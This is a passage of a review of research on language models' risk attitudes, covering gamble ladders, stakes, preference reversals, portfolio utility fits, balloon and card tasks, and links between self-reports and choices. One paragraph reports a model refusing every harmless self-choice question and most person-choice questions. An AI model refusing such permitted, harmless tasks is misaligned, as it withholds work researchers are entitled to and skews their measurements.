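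Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, varied the probabilities. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. One pair offered an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so taking the sure amount gives up an eighth of the expected value. In the loss version, however, a sure loss of 3,500 is better on average than an 80% chance of losing 5,000.

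Ge and colleagues correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value, and the models fell into two groups. Three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1. Four conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5. The conversational models also changed their choices much more when the options swapped places or when gains became losses. None of the seven models chose much like the human sample, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Haiku. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the imaginary agent's, though the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value.

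Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight model suggest that the split comes from training. Qwen2.5-7B behaves like a conversational model in its ordinary version and like a reasoning model in the version its developers trained for mathematics. Larger Qwen models and the Olmo family show the same difference. Olmo's developers publish models from intermediate stages of training, and the difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

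A model's group assignment is more reliable than its estimated prospect-theory parameters. Ge and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and 1.33 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. These estimates imply that the first model values gains cautiously and the second boldly, yet their choices on the described gambles had a correlation of at least 0.98. Three pairs of gambles constrain the parameters so little that very different values can produce the same choices.

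The human estimates show the same weakness. The estimated σ for people was 0.87 under one version of the theory and 0.04, which would be extreme risk aversion, under another. The two versions fit about equally well but handle losses differently. When every payoff is a loss, λ multiplies all the values, and so does the parameter for how decisively someone picks the better option. Doubling one therefore has the same effect as doubling the other, and the fitting procedure can compensate for this ambiguity by distorting σ and γ. For this reason, Ge and colleagues advise caution with the exact numbers. A single loss-aversion figure reported for a model calls for the same caution, unless the gambles mix gains with losses.

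### Raising the stakes

Under the utility function x^(1−r) / (1−r), multiplying every payoff by the same number multiplies the certainty equivalent by that number too. The risk premium should therefore be the same percentage of the expected value at $10 as at $10 million.

To test how models respond to scale, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles with even odds of paying half or one and a half times the expected value. They raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million and offered 41 sure amounts at each level, a much finer ladder than the one for tokens. The approximate risk premiums were as follows. (The paper prints them with the opposite sign, so that a negative number there means risk aversion.)

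| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the top of the scale, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million for certain rather than an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. For Opus 5, *r* would have to rise from about 0.4 at one end of its row to about 1.1 at the other, so no single value fits the whole row.

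The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so arithmetic errors cannot explain this. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four frontier models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, since Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as real payoffs grew. Alternatively, the training that makes chat models careful may make them more cautious when more is at stake. As with the token gamble, the models may also value each extra dollar less than the last.

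In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models, many of them small, two standard risk tasks. In one, the model has $10 and decides how much to stake on a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model should stake everything. In the other task, the model picks one of six gambles with even odds, ranging from a certain 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The last two gambles have the same expected value, so only a risk-seeking model has a reason to prefer the one with the wider spread.

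Some models staked the whole $10 and others staked nothing. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the amounts by 10 and by 100, the models roughly kept their order. The original ranking explained between 45% and 64% of the variation in the new rankings on these two tasks. This is compatible with Mikaelson's result, because models can all become more cautious while keeping their order. A stable ranking helps someone choose the model that takes the most risk, but it is less useful for predicting how a model tested with $1,000 will handle a much larger sum.

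### Choosing for someone else

In the token experiments, Mikaelson and colleagues also changed who would receive the tokens. Nine models chose for themselves, for a person, or for another AI. When choosing for somebody else, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five of the nine distinguished between recipients:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
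| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The other four, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 for every recipient.

All five models in the table were most cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 came close to the 7.5 tokens that Tversky and Kahneman's typical values imply, which fits the instruction to estimate what the recipient would want. Their lower scores may be forecasts that people dislike risk, which a model can make without being risk-averse itself. A risk-neutral model would score near 10.5 or 9.5, depending on how it breaks the tie at exactly 10 tokens, so most of Llama's apparent shift could come from that one choice.

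The researchers then gave the tokens a use. In some prompts, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processor cores the recipient would get. In others, it determined how strongly the recipient's future answers would be steered towards helpful behavior. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences. Of the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those changes were towards the sure amount.

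Opus 5 lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.51 tokens when its own tokens bought processor cores and by 1.06 when they bought steering. Money for a person had no reliable effect, perhaps because Opus 5 was already cautious on a person's behalf. Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.67 when a person stood to gain money, but not when its own tokens bought cores or steering.

The results for cores and steering are hard to interpret as risk attitudes, because the prompts specified that more tokens meant more of the good but gave no exchange rate. A model that is indifferent to uncertainty may still have a reason to take the sure amount if it treats the first few cores as the most helpful or is unsure that stronger steering is always better. This is less of a problem in the dollar version, since the rate is explicit and $200 is a small sum.

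Choice tasks also produce no data when a model refuses to choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question in which it had to choose for itself, even when the tokens had no consequence, and 69% of those in which it had to choose for a person. When no recipient was specified, it still refused up to a third of the time at some payoffs. Opus 5 answered all 17,750 of its questions. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their comparison of models because the answers it gave might not represent those it withheld.

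### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model with one attitude to risk should put a higher price on the gamble it prefers. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often don't do this. Many people will choose, say, an 80% chance of $5 over a 20% chance of $20 but ask a higher price for the second gamble, even though both are worth $4 on average.

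A preregistered experiment repeated this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using 28 such pairs of gambles and 25,920 calls in all. Each choice and each price came from a separate conversation.

Let *q* be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and *s* the probability that a price for the safer gamble exceeds a price for the riskier one, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is then

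q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%.

This measure counts some noise as inconsistency. A model that chose and priced at random would score 50%. The experiment therefore also measures the smallest inconsistency compatible with the answers, which is the distance between *q* and *s*. In the example, this is 45 points, so at least 45% of the choice-price pairs must conflict, however the choices and prices are matched.

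With the models' reasoning at its lowest setting, inconsistency averaged 48.4%, and at least 34.2 percentage points of that could not be noise in this sense. At the highest setting, the figures were 30.7% and 27.1 points. Most of the conflicts followed the pattern Lichtenstein and Slovic found, in which the safer gamble is chosen but the riskier one is priced higher. At the lowest setting, the models did this in 38.9% of cases and the opposite in 9.5%. They made few errors when one gamble was better in every respect, so they could evidently compare gambles.

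One explanation, which psychologists first proposed for people, is that the form of the answer affects which feature of a gamble matters most. A price is an amount of money, so asking for one draws attention to the payoffs. Asking for a choice doesn't, so the higher probability can matter more. The models may also have learned the pattern from text about preference reversals, which many textbooks cover.

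A researcher who measured these models by their choices would call them more cautious than one who measured them by the prices they assign to gambles. Businesses that use a model both to recommend options and to value them could run into the same conflict. A higher reasoning setting would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

### Whether one utility function fits

Within a single kind of task, a simple utility function can fit a model's choices surprisingly well. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the score for each letter directly from the open-weight models and estimated the scores for the other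 models from repeated answers.

They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(s² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, *s* is the standard deviation and β is the strength of risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30. With Qwen's β, the riskier portfolio has the higher value, 8.8 against 5.6. With Ministral's, the safer one wins by 4.4 to 0.1. Two people who put the same question to these two models would get opposite advice.

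The function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. The models also ranked portfolios consistently. They never favored a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative, and they seldom preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The models' strength of preference was much less steady. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two. This should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two, but it did in every model. On an index where 1 means no effect, scores ranged from 0.92 for the small Llama 3.1 to 0.12 for Gemma 4. Many models also chose by position when both portfolios were identical. That is harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way, but a model that is nearly indifferent between two different portfolios might also decide by position or by what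 other options are offered.

A fitted β fairly summarizes how these models choose between portfolios in a fixed format, but it would be a mistake to apply it to other gambles. The stakes experiment rules out a constant *r* for the frontier models, and the pricing experiment shows that a ranking can depend on the form of the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues do not fit a common utility function across their tasks because, they argue, earlier research on language models does not support one.

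### A calculation or an attitude

GPT-5.6 Sol answers the token gamble with its expected value, and the answer barely changes when the researchers reword the question. The model may have a very stable, neutral attitude to risk, or it may simply be multiplying 20 by 0.5 and comparing the result with the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues favor the second explanation. A calculation gives the same result in any wording, so it would account for both the neutrality and the stability.

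Their older OpenAI models provide some support. These were closer to neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the comparison easier. The split that Ge and colleagues found between models with and without mathematical training points the same way. And Opus 5, the least neutral of the four frontier models in the stability test, was also the least stable. (The text of the paper calls it the most stable, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

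The evidence suggests that older models could calculate expected value. Mikaelson's team had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value, most of them in realistic scenarios. In 11 of the 14 models, at least 93% of these answers stated an expected value, and the stated value was rarely wrong. The older models had done the calculation and then chosen based on something else in the scenario. Among answers that did follow expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning may not reflect what determined an answer, but it suggests that newer models rely more on a calculation that older models could already do.

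The expected-value calculation also doesn't explain everything that newer models do. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol had the expected value available and still gave up about 8% of it for certainty. The portfolio study printed the expected return beside each option, so a model that only compared averages would have had a β of zero, but none did. Those were older models answering without reasoning, which may matter. Still, the evidence fits models that use expected value by default but can be swayed by other considerations better than it fits models that use expected value alone.

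A risk-neutral attitude and a habit of computing averages lead to the same choices when a gamble's odds are stated, but can lead to different ones when they aren't. For example, a model deciding whether to delete a file that might be important has to guess the probabilities before a preference for the higher average gives it much guidance. It could be cautious or reckless there and still be consistent with all its answers on the ladder. A near-neutral score is therefore good evidence of how a model will treat other gambles with stated odds, but weak evidence of how it will treat uncertainty in general.

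### Choices that cost nothing

No model in these experiments received any tokens. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research on what models prefer has this flaw. A model whose choice has no consequences has only stated a preference. Economists reserve the term "revealed preference" for choices that have consequences for the chooser, because people often don't do what they said they would once they face the consequences.

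In their own experiments, the choice has a modest consequence, because the model has to do whichever of two tasks it picks. For example, it might choose between converting 10 Roman numerals and converting 20. Across 20 models, the shorter version was usually more popular when the work was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. None of the tasks was a gamble, but the design could easily be adapted to include one. A model could choose between 15 conversions for certain and a coin flip between none and 30, and then do the resulting number of conversions.

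By this standard, the ladder of sure amounts is closer to a questionnaire than it looks. Mikaelson's team did not try to persuade the models that the payoffs were real, and the processor cores and steering existed only as sentences in a prompt. Those sentences changed many models' answers, so the models responded to the description, but this does not show how they would act if the cores existed. If a questionnaire and a lottery of this kind agreed, the agreement would be between two kinds of statement.

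The objection has limits. A model choosing between described gambles is not asked to describe itself, so it has less opportunity to flatter itself than it does on a questionnaire. It is also unclear what would count as a real payoff for a model. Even when a model has to do the task it chose, it only writes more text, and it is unknown whether writing a longer list of Roman numerals makes the model any worse off.

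The model receives no payoff from a described gamble, but how much this matters depends on how the model is used. Many people ask chatbots which investment or insurance plan to choose, and the model has no stake in those questions either. For that use, its answers to described gambles are a direct sample of the behavior that matters, and the differences between Qwen and Ministral would appear in the advice customers get. An agent that spends from a real budget is different because its choices change what it can do next.

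## Balloon-pumping and card-turning tasks

In a described gamble, the player picks one of two options. In the balloon and card tasks, the player decides when to stop, and each extra pump or card raises both the possible winnings and the chance of a loss. Taking more risk increases average winnings only up to a point, after which it reduces them. In many versions, players also have to work out the odds as they play, as an agent often must in real work.

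### The balloon task

Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task in 2002. Each round works like this:

1. A new balloon appears, and the player's temporary bank is empty.
2. Each pump adds a fixed sum to the temporary bank, such as one cent.
3. The player can stop at any time and move the money to a permanent bank.
4. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses whatever is in the temporary bank.

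Players usually get 30 balloons and know only that each will burst at some point. According to *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment*, which used the original design, the limit is 128 pumps and the chance that pump *i* bursts the balloon is 1/(128 − *i* + 1). The chance is 1/128 on the first pump and 1/127 on the second, and it keeps rising until the last pump is certain to burst the balloon. This is the same as drawing the burst point at random from 1 to 128.

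With *N* equally likely burst points, a balloon survives *k* pumps with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. At one point per pump, a player who plans to stop at *k* earns on average

k(N − k) / N

In a balloon task with *N* possible burst points, average winnings are highest when the player stops at *N*/2 pumps. *The Effect of Response Inhibition Training on Risky Decision-Making Task Performance* uses 32 possible burst points, so the best plan is to stop at 16 pumps, which earns 8 points per balloon on average. Half the balloons burst under this plan, so a player who rarely bursts one is too careful to maximize winnings.

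Under the utility function used for described gambles, a cautious player's best stopping point is *N*(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*), where a higher *r* means more aversion to risk. GPT-4.1's answers to the token gamble imply an *r* of 0.29, which would mean stopping at 13 pumps out of 32 and earning an average of 7.7 points per balloon instead of 8. Because moderate caution changes the stopping point by only three pumps and barely lowers the score, noise can easily hide it.

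The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Researchers leave out the burst ones because a burst cuts the player's plan short, but this biases the score. Suppose a player plans 8 pumps on half the balloons and 24 on the other half, with 32 equally likely burst points. Three quarters of the first group survive and one quarter of the second, so the score is 12, although the player planned an average of 16. A player who never stops bursts every balloon and gets no score.

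### The card task

Bernd Figner and colleagues published the Columbia Card Task in 2009. The player sees 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards, how much a gain card adds and how much a loss card subtracts. In the "hot" version, the player turns cards one at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, the player says in advance how many cards to turn and gets no feedback. A loss card ends the round in both versions.

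Hot rounds have the same problem as burst balloons, since a player who hits a loss card on the fourth turn might have meant to turn over 20 cards. The cold version avoids this by recording how many cards the player plans to turn over.

Studies differ in whether a loss card also wipes out what the player has already won in that round. Take a board with one loss card, 10 points per gain card and a 250-point penalty. If the loss card wipes out the gains as well, planning to turn over *k* cards earns on average

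[(32 − k) × 10k − 250k] / 32 = k(70 − 10k) / 32

The best plan is to turn 3 or 4 cards. If the player keeps the earlier gains and loses only the penalty, the average for turning k cards is k(65 − 5k)/32, and the best plan is to turn 6 or 7.

*A censored mixture model for modeling risk taking* (2020) describes a common human version with gains of 10 or 30 points, penalties of 250 or 750, and one or three loss cards. Those combinations make eight boards. On four of them, even the first card loses points on average, so the best plan is to turn over none. These are the best plans for the other four under each rule:

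| Gain | Penalty | Loss cards | Earlier gains kept | Earlier gains wiped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 1 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |
| 30 | 250 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 30 | 750 | 1 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |
| 30 | 250 | 3 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 |

On the second board, turning over 20 cards is slightly cautious if the player keeps earlier gains after hitting a loss card, and much too bold if the loss card wipes them out.

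The prompts given to language models differ on whether a loss card wipes out the round's earlier gains. One prompt in the steering study by Kocielnik and colleagues specifies that it does, and that it also adds a penalty. The prompt in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) states only that a bad card means "you lose points and the game ends". This most naturally means that earlier gains are kept, but a model could read it either way, so two models with the same attitude to risk could give answers 11 cards apart.

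*The Personality Illusion* also converts the number of cards to a scale from 1 to 5 and labels 16 cards "moderate risk" regardless of the payoffs. On the 10-point board above, planning to turn over 16 cards loses points on average under both rules.

### Turning the games into text

In the closest copy of the original balloon task, the model makes one decision at a time. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven psychology experiments for language models, includes this version. It used three types of balloon, labeled A, B and C, with ten balloons of each type. The chance of bursting on the first pump was 1/32, 1/8 or 1/128 depending on the type, and it rose with each pump. The prompt did not give the odds. The model could learn about the types only from the prompt's list of earlier balloons, which gave each balloon's type, the number of pumps, the points earned and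 whether it had exploded.

If the chance of bursting rises as in the original task, the best stopping points for the three balloon types are 16, 4 and 64 pumps. A player who used them would earn 420 points on average over the 30 balloons, while one who ignored the types and always planned 16 pumps would average 220. Learning the balloon types therefore affects the total more than small differences in caution do.

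In this format, playing the best strategy takes about 650 separate decisions on average, while asking for each number in advance takes 30. Kocielnik and colleagues ask in advance for both games, as a 2008 version of the balloon game for people did.

As with questionnaires, researchers can sample the answer or read the probabilities directly. Kocielnik's team read the probabilities and scored them as they did for DOSPERT items, here comparing numbers above half the maximum with all the others. This worked well for cards, where valid numbers had a median of 98% of the probability. For balloons the median was only 4%, because the models rarely replied with a bare number. If 3% of the probability is on low numbers and 1% on high ones, the score is ln(0.01/0.03), or about −1.1, regardless of what the model would have done in the other 96% of cases. The researchers point out that this doesn't affect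 comparisons within the balloon task, but the score is a weak guide to how many pumps a model would choose.

The halfway cutoff also suits balloons better than cards. If a balloon's possible burst points are all equally likely, the best place to stop is half the maximum, but on most card boards the best number of cards to turn is far below 16. On the 10-point board, turning 3 cards is sensible and turning 12 is reckless, yet a model's score would hardly change if it moved from 3 to 12.

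### What models have done

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA-2. The seven well-known models they highlight all did poorly on the balloon task, although GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human level on most other tasks. The models tended to risk either nothing or everything. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version earned the same score even though they were at opposite extremes of risk-taking. This is possible because never pumping and never stopping both earn nothing.

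Because some models never stopped pumping, Coda-Forno's team counted all pumps, including those on burst balloons. This gives every model a score but pushes scores at the top of the scale closer together. With 32 possible burst points, a player who never stops averages 16.5 pumps, while one who plans to stop at the optimal 16 averages 12.25.

The prompt may have contributed to the extremes. The example printed in the paper does not include the number of times the model has already pumped the current balloon. If later prompts also omitted this count, the text stayed the same from one pump to the next. Because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes answers deterministic, a model that pumped once would then have kept pumping until the balloon burst.

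Proprietary models also took more risks than open-source ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Only six of the 35 models were proprietary, and 24 of the 29 open-source ones were derived from LLaMA-2. A high score can mean that a model failed to stop, so I would not read this as a difference in willingness to take risks.

Newer models have had trouble with the same task when they answer without reasoning. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, ran it on Qwen3, a 2025 family of open-weight models with an optional thinking mode. They compared direct answers with several ways of using more computation on each decision, including their own method, which prompts the model through structured reasoning steps. Each score in the table shows the points earned in one run, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human average.

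| Thinking mode off | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.001 | 0.051 |
| Majority vote over many answers | −0.039 | 0.042 |
| Repeated reconsideration | −0.034 | −0.002 |
| Structured reasoning steps | 0.267 | 0.055 |

In the wider comparison by Javadov's team, the built-in thinking mode did better on balloons than the structured prompts. The team conclude that prompting alone does not easily bring out this ability. Because the scores measure success, we can't tell from them whether Qwen3 was timid or reckless. A random player who flips a coin before each pump makes only about one pump per balloon, so either timid or reckless play could produce a score near zero.

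### What a score mixes together

A player who stops at 5 pumps when the limit is 32 may be extremely risk-averse, with an *r* of about 0.8, or may be risk-neutral but believe that the balloon will burst within 10 pumps. Further play doesn't easily correct that belief, because someone who stops early sees few bursts and never finds out how many more pumps the balloon would have taken. With a limit of 128, a player who always stops at 5 pumps will burst only about one balloon in 30.

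The simplest remedy is to state the odds, as human studies sometimes do. In *The moderating role of legal emotions*, the experimenter told students that each balloon could explode after any number of pumps from 1 to 128. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) instead measures models' beliefs and relates them to their decisions. Most of the models in that study had a consistent relationship between belief and decision within each task, and most also kept their relative position across quite different tasks. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in raw scores may come from beliefs.

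When a task states the odds, players don't have to learn them, but the results can still be misread. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players see the odds and decide how much of their points to stake. People staked more as the odds improved, while DeepSeek and one of the GPT models staked about 90% whatever the odds. The paper interprets this as the strongest appetite for risk. But staking as much as possible gives the highest expected score whenever the odds are better than even, so these models may simply have been close to risk-neutral.

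Arithmetic affects choices most when the prompt gives all the numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models mostly follow expected value in lotteries. If they do the same with cards, their answers should match the table of best plans, and differences between models would mainly reflect which payoff rule each had assumed. Boards where the best plan is to turn over no cards are a useful check, because a model that turns over ten either has miscalculated or is risk-seeking. Asking it separately for the average payoff of turning over ten cards would help to tell which.

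A researcher can also check whether the numbers affect the choice. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes transcripts of the hot card task in two forms, one with the real numbers and one that says only "some points" and "some loss cards". A model that turns over equally many cards in both is probably repeating a fixed pattern rather than responding to the numbers.

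The instructions can also override a model's risk attitude. The prompt in *The Personality Illusion* sets the goal of maximizing total points, which is close to telling the model to be risk-neutral. CogBench's prompt first sets the goal of getting as many points as possible "without popping the balloon" and later the goal of maximizing the final score. These goals conflict, since the highest average score requires popping about half the balloons. A model that stops after two pumps may be obeying the first instruction. A prompt meant to measure risk attitude should describe the payoffs without setting a goal.

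Some answers may reflect a bias toward particular numbers or labels. People's card choices also cluster at certain numbers, according to *A censored mixture model for modeling risk taking*. In CogBench's example prompt, the model answers 1 to stop and 0 to inflate, so a bias toward the digit 1 would look like caution. Swapping the labels would reveal this bias. In the card task, researchers can change the deck size and payoffs so that the best number of cards to turn is different. If a model still answers 10, it is probably biased toward that number.

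Finally, a model may remember the published task. CogBench generates its balloons by program, so a model cannot have memorized where each one bursts, but it may know the game and how people usually play it. Transcripts of human play also exist as training data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) turned 160 psychology experiments into text and trained a model on more than 10 million human choices. *The Personality Illusion* counters that having seen a task does not give a model a coherent link between its self-description and its behavior. That reasonably defends the paper's finding that the two do not match, but it doesn't help interpret a single score. A new cover story with unfamiliar numbers would be a better safeguard, as would leaving out the task's name, which appears in the planned-behavior items of Kocielnik and colleagues.

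Rounds played in one conversation are not independent. The result of one card round affects people's choices in the next. Similarly, a model that has just read that its balloon exploded may stop earlier in the next round, either in reaction to the loss or because it has learned something about that type of balloon. Running some rounds in fresh conversations with the odds stated would isolate the effect of the loss itself.

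### Balloon scores and self-reports in people

The balloon task is reputed to match people's self-reports better than most choice tasks do. Lejuez's team reported in 2002 that scores on the task correlated significantly with questionnaires on risk-related traits and with people's reports of real-world risks. *Modulation of Risky Choices in Recently Abstinent Dependent Cocaine Users* contrasts this result with other behavioral measures, which had consistently agreed poorly with questionnaires.

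A significant correlation can still be small. The Basel and Berlin study included the balloon task among its choice tasks, which on average barely correlated with questionnaires. None of these tasks met the study's stricter criterion for reflecting a general risk preference. This larger study is the better guide, and it shows that a balloon score reveals very little about a person's stated attitude.

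Coda-Forno and colleagues cite the 2002 correlations when they describe the task. They acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that their tasks predict language models' behavior outside the laboratory.

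## Whether a model's answers predict its choices

A questionnaire score helps predict risky choices if higher scores go with riskier play. Researchers can check this across models, by comparing each model's average score with its average number of cards, or across repeated runs of a single model. The two checks can give opposite results. In this invented example, three models complete three runs each, rating their willingness to take risks from 1 to 7 and then playing the card task in every run.

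| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rating 2, 7 cards | rating 3, 6 cards | rating 4, 5 cards | rating 3, 6 cards |
| B | rating 3, 11 cards | rating 4, 10 cards | rating 5, 9 cards | rating 4, 10 cards |
| C | rating 4, 15 cards | rating 5, 14 cards | rating 6, 13 cards | rating 5, 14 cards |

The averages in the last column have a correlation of 1, so a buyer who wants the most cautious of the three models can rely on the ratings. Within each model the correlation is −1, so someone who uses model B should expect fewer cards from a run in which it rates itself higher. Pooling all nine runs gives a correlation of 0.51, which describes neither the relationship between models nor the one within each model.

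In people, questionnaires and choice tasks correlate at about 0.1. That figure comes from comparing one person with another, so its closest counterpart for language models is a correlation across models. But the two most detailed studies of self-reports and the card task in language models look mainly at runs within each model.

### Broad traits and the card task

*The Personality Illusion* studied 12 language models trained to follow instructions, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals.

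The researchers measured five behaviors in separate conversations: the number of cards turned over, stereotyping in a word-sorting test, giving way to a user's opinion on moral dilemmas, and two kinds of honesty about confidence. They ran each measure 27 times per model, using three minimal system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. One system prompt was blank, and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions".

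The researchers then estimated whether each behavior rose or fell with each trait score, and compared the direction with findings from people. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Twelve models, five behaviors and six traits make 360 possible associations. About 86 of them (24%) were significant, compared with the 18 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone therefore doesn't easily explain the number of associations, but human psychology didn't help predict their direction. A researcher would have to run the behavioral test on each model to find the direction, which would make the questionnaire unnecessary.

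For the card task, the study's appendix reports coefficients for groups of models. A positive coefficient means that higher scores on the trait were associated with more cards.

| Trait | Direction in people | All 12 models | Six small models | Six large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | more risk | −0.43 | −0.66 | 1.51 |
| Conscientiousness | less risk | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 |
| Extraversion | more risk | −0.66 | −1.89 | 1.05 |
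| Agreeableness | less risk | −0.96 | −0.13 | −2.15 |
| Neuroticism | unclear | −0.79 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Self-regulation | less risk | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

None of these 18 coefficients is significant at the 5% level. Across all 12 models, only agreeableness matches the human direction, out of the five traits with a clear expectation. It is also the only one of the six traits whose coefficient has the same sign in small and large models.

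The appendix also reports results separately for the four Qwen models and the four LLaMA models. Among the Qwen models, higher self-regulation was associated with fewer cards, as it is in people. The coefficient was −0.16 and significant at the 0.1% level, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of running many tests. But the coefficient for the LLaMA models was 0.05, so the association seems to be specific to the Qwen family.

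Large models did somewhat better when the researchers counted directions across all five behaviors. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above 50%. A later study retested this model and found mixed results.

### Questions about the game itself

Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior. Intentions to do a specific thing correlate more strongly with doing it, at about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the Big Five with their 13 planned-behavior items, which ask about a named strategy in the card task.

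The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. In the same-session version, the model first rated statements about a loss-averse strategy or, in other runs, a gain-seeking one, such as whether it intended to follow that strategy. It then played 20 rounds of a game, choosing each time how many of the 32 cards to turn over. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with the answers, and the questionnaire did not mention that a game would follow.

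Each model supplied about 54 pairs of self-report and behavior, from 27 combinations of settings and two strategies. The researchers scored behavior by how well it fitted the strategy in the questionnaire, so turning over few cards earned a high score after the loss-averse items and a low one after the gain-seeking items. In the separate-session version, the model played in a new conversation that did not contain its questionnaire answers.

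The table gives the average correlation within models. The rows for honesty and sycophancy use the items that best matched behavior in the same session.

| Self-report and behavior | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Intention items, card task | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Best Big Five trait, card task | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Attitude items, honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Intention items, sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |

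(One table in the paper labels the card-task figures as perceived control, but its other tables show that they are for intention.)

The drop from 0.22 to 0.12 is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to +0.26, so the results are compatible with both no drop and the link disappearing.

The average correlation of 0.22 describes few of the models well. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.78, Qwen3-235B had 0.53 and Mistral Large had 0.50, but the median was 0.09 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.21. Qwen3-235B averaged 0.72 across all four tasks in the same session but −0.14 in separate sessions, so its 82% in the earlier study is weak evidence of a lasting link between its self-reports and its choices.

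Within models, Big Five scores did not reliably predict behavior on the four tasks, the last of which tested implicit bias. Only 3 of 88 same-session correlations were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the predicted direction.

Kocielnik and colleagues also averaged their same-session planned-behavior results across the card task, honesty and sycophancy, using two sets of items for each task. The average was 0.40, which they describe as reaching the human level for intentions. But the human figure comes from comparing different people, while theirs comes from comparing runs of the same model, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

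#### Unstable answers

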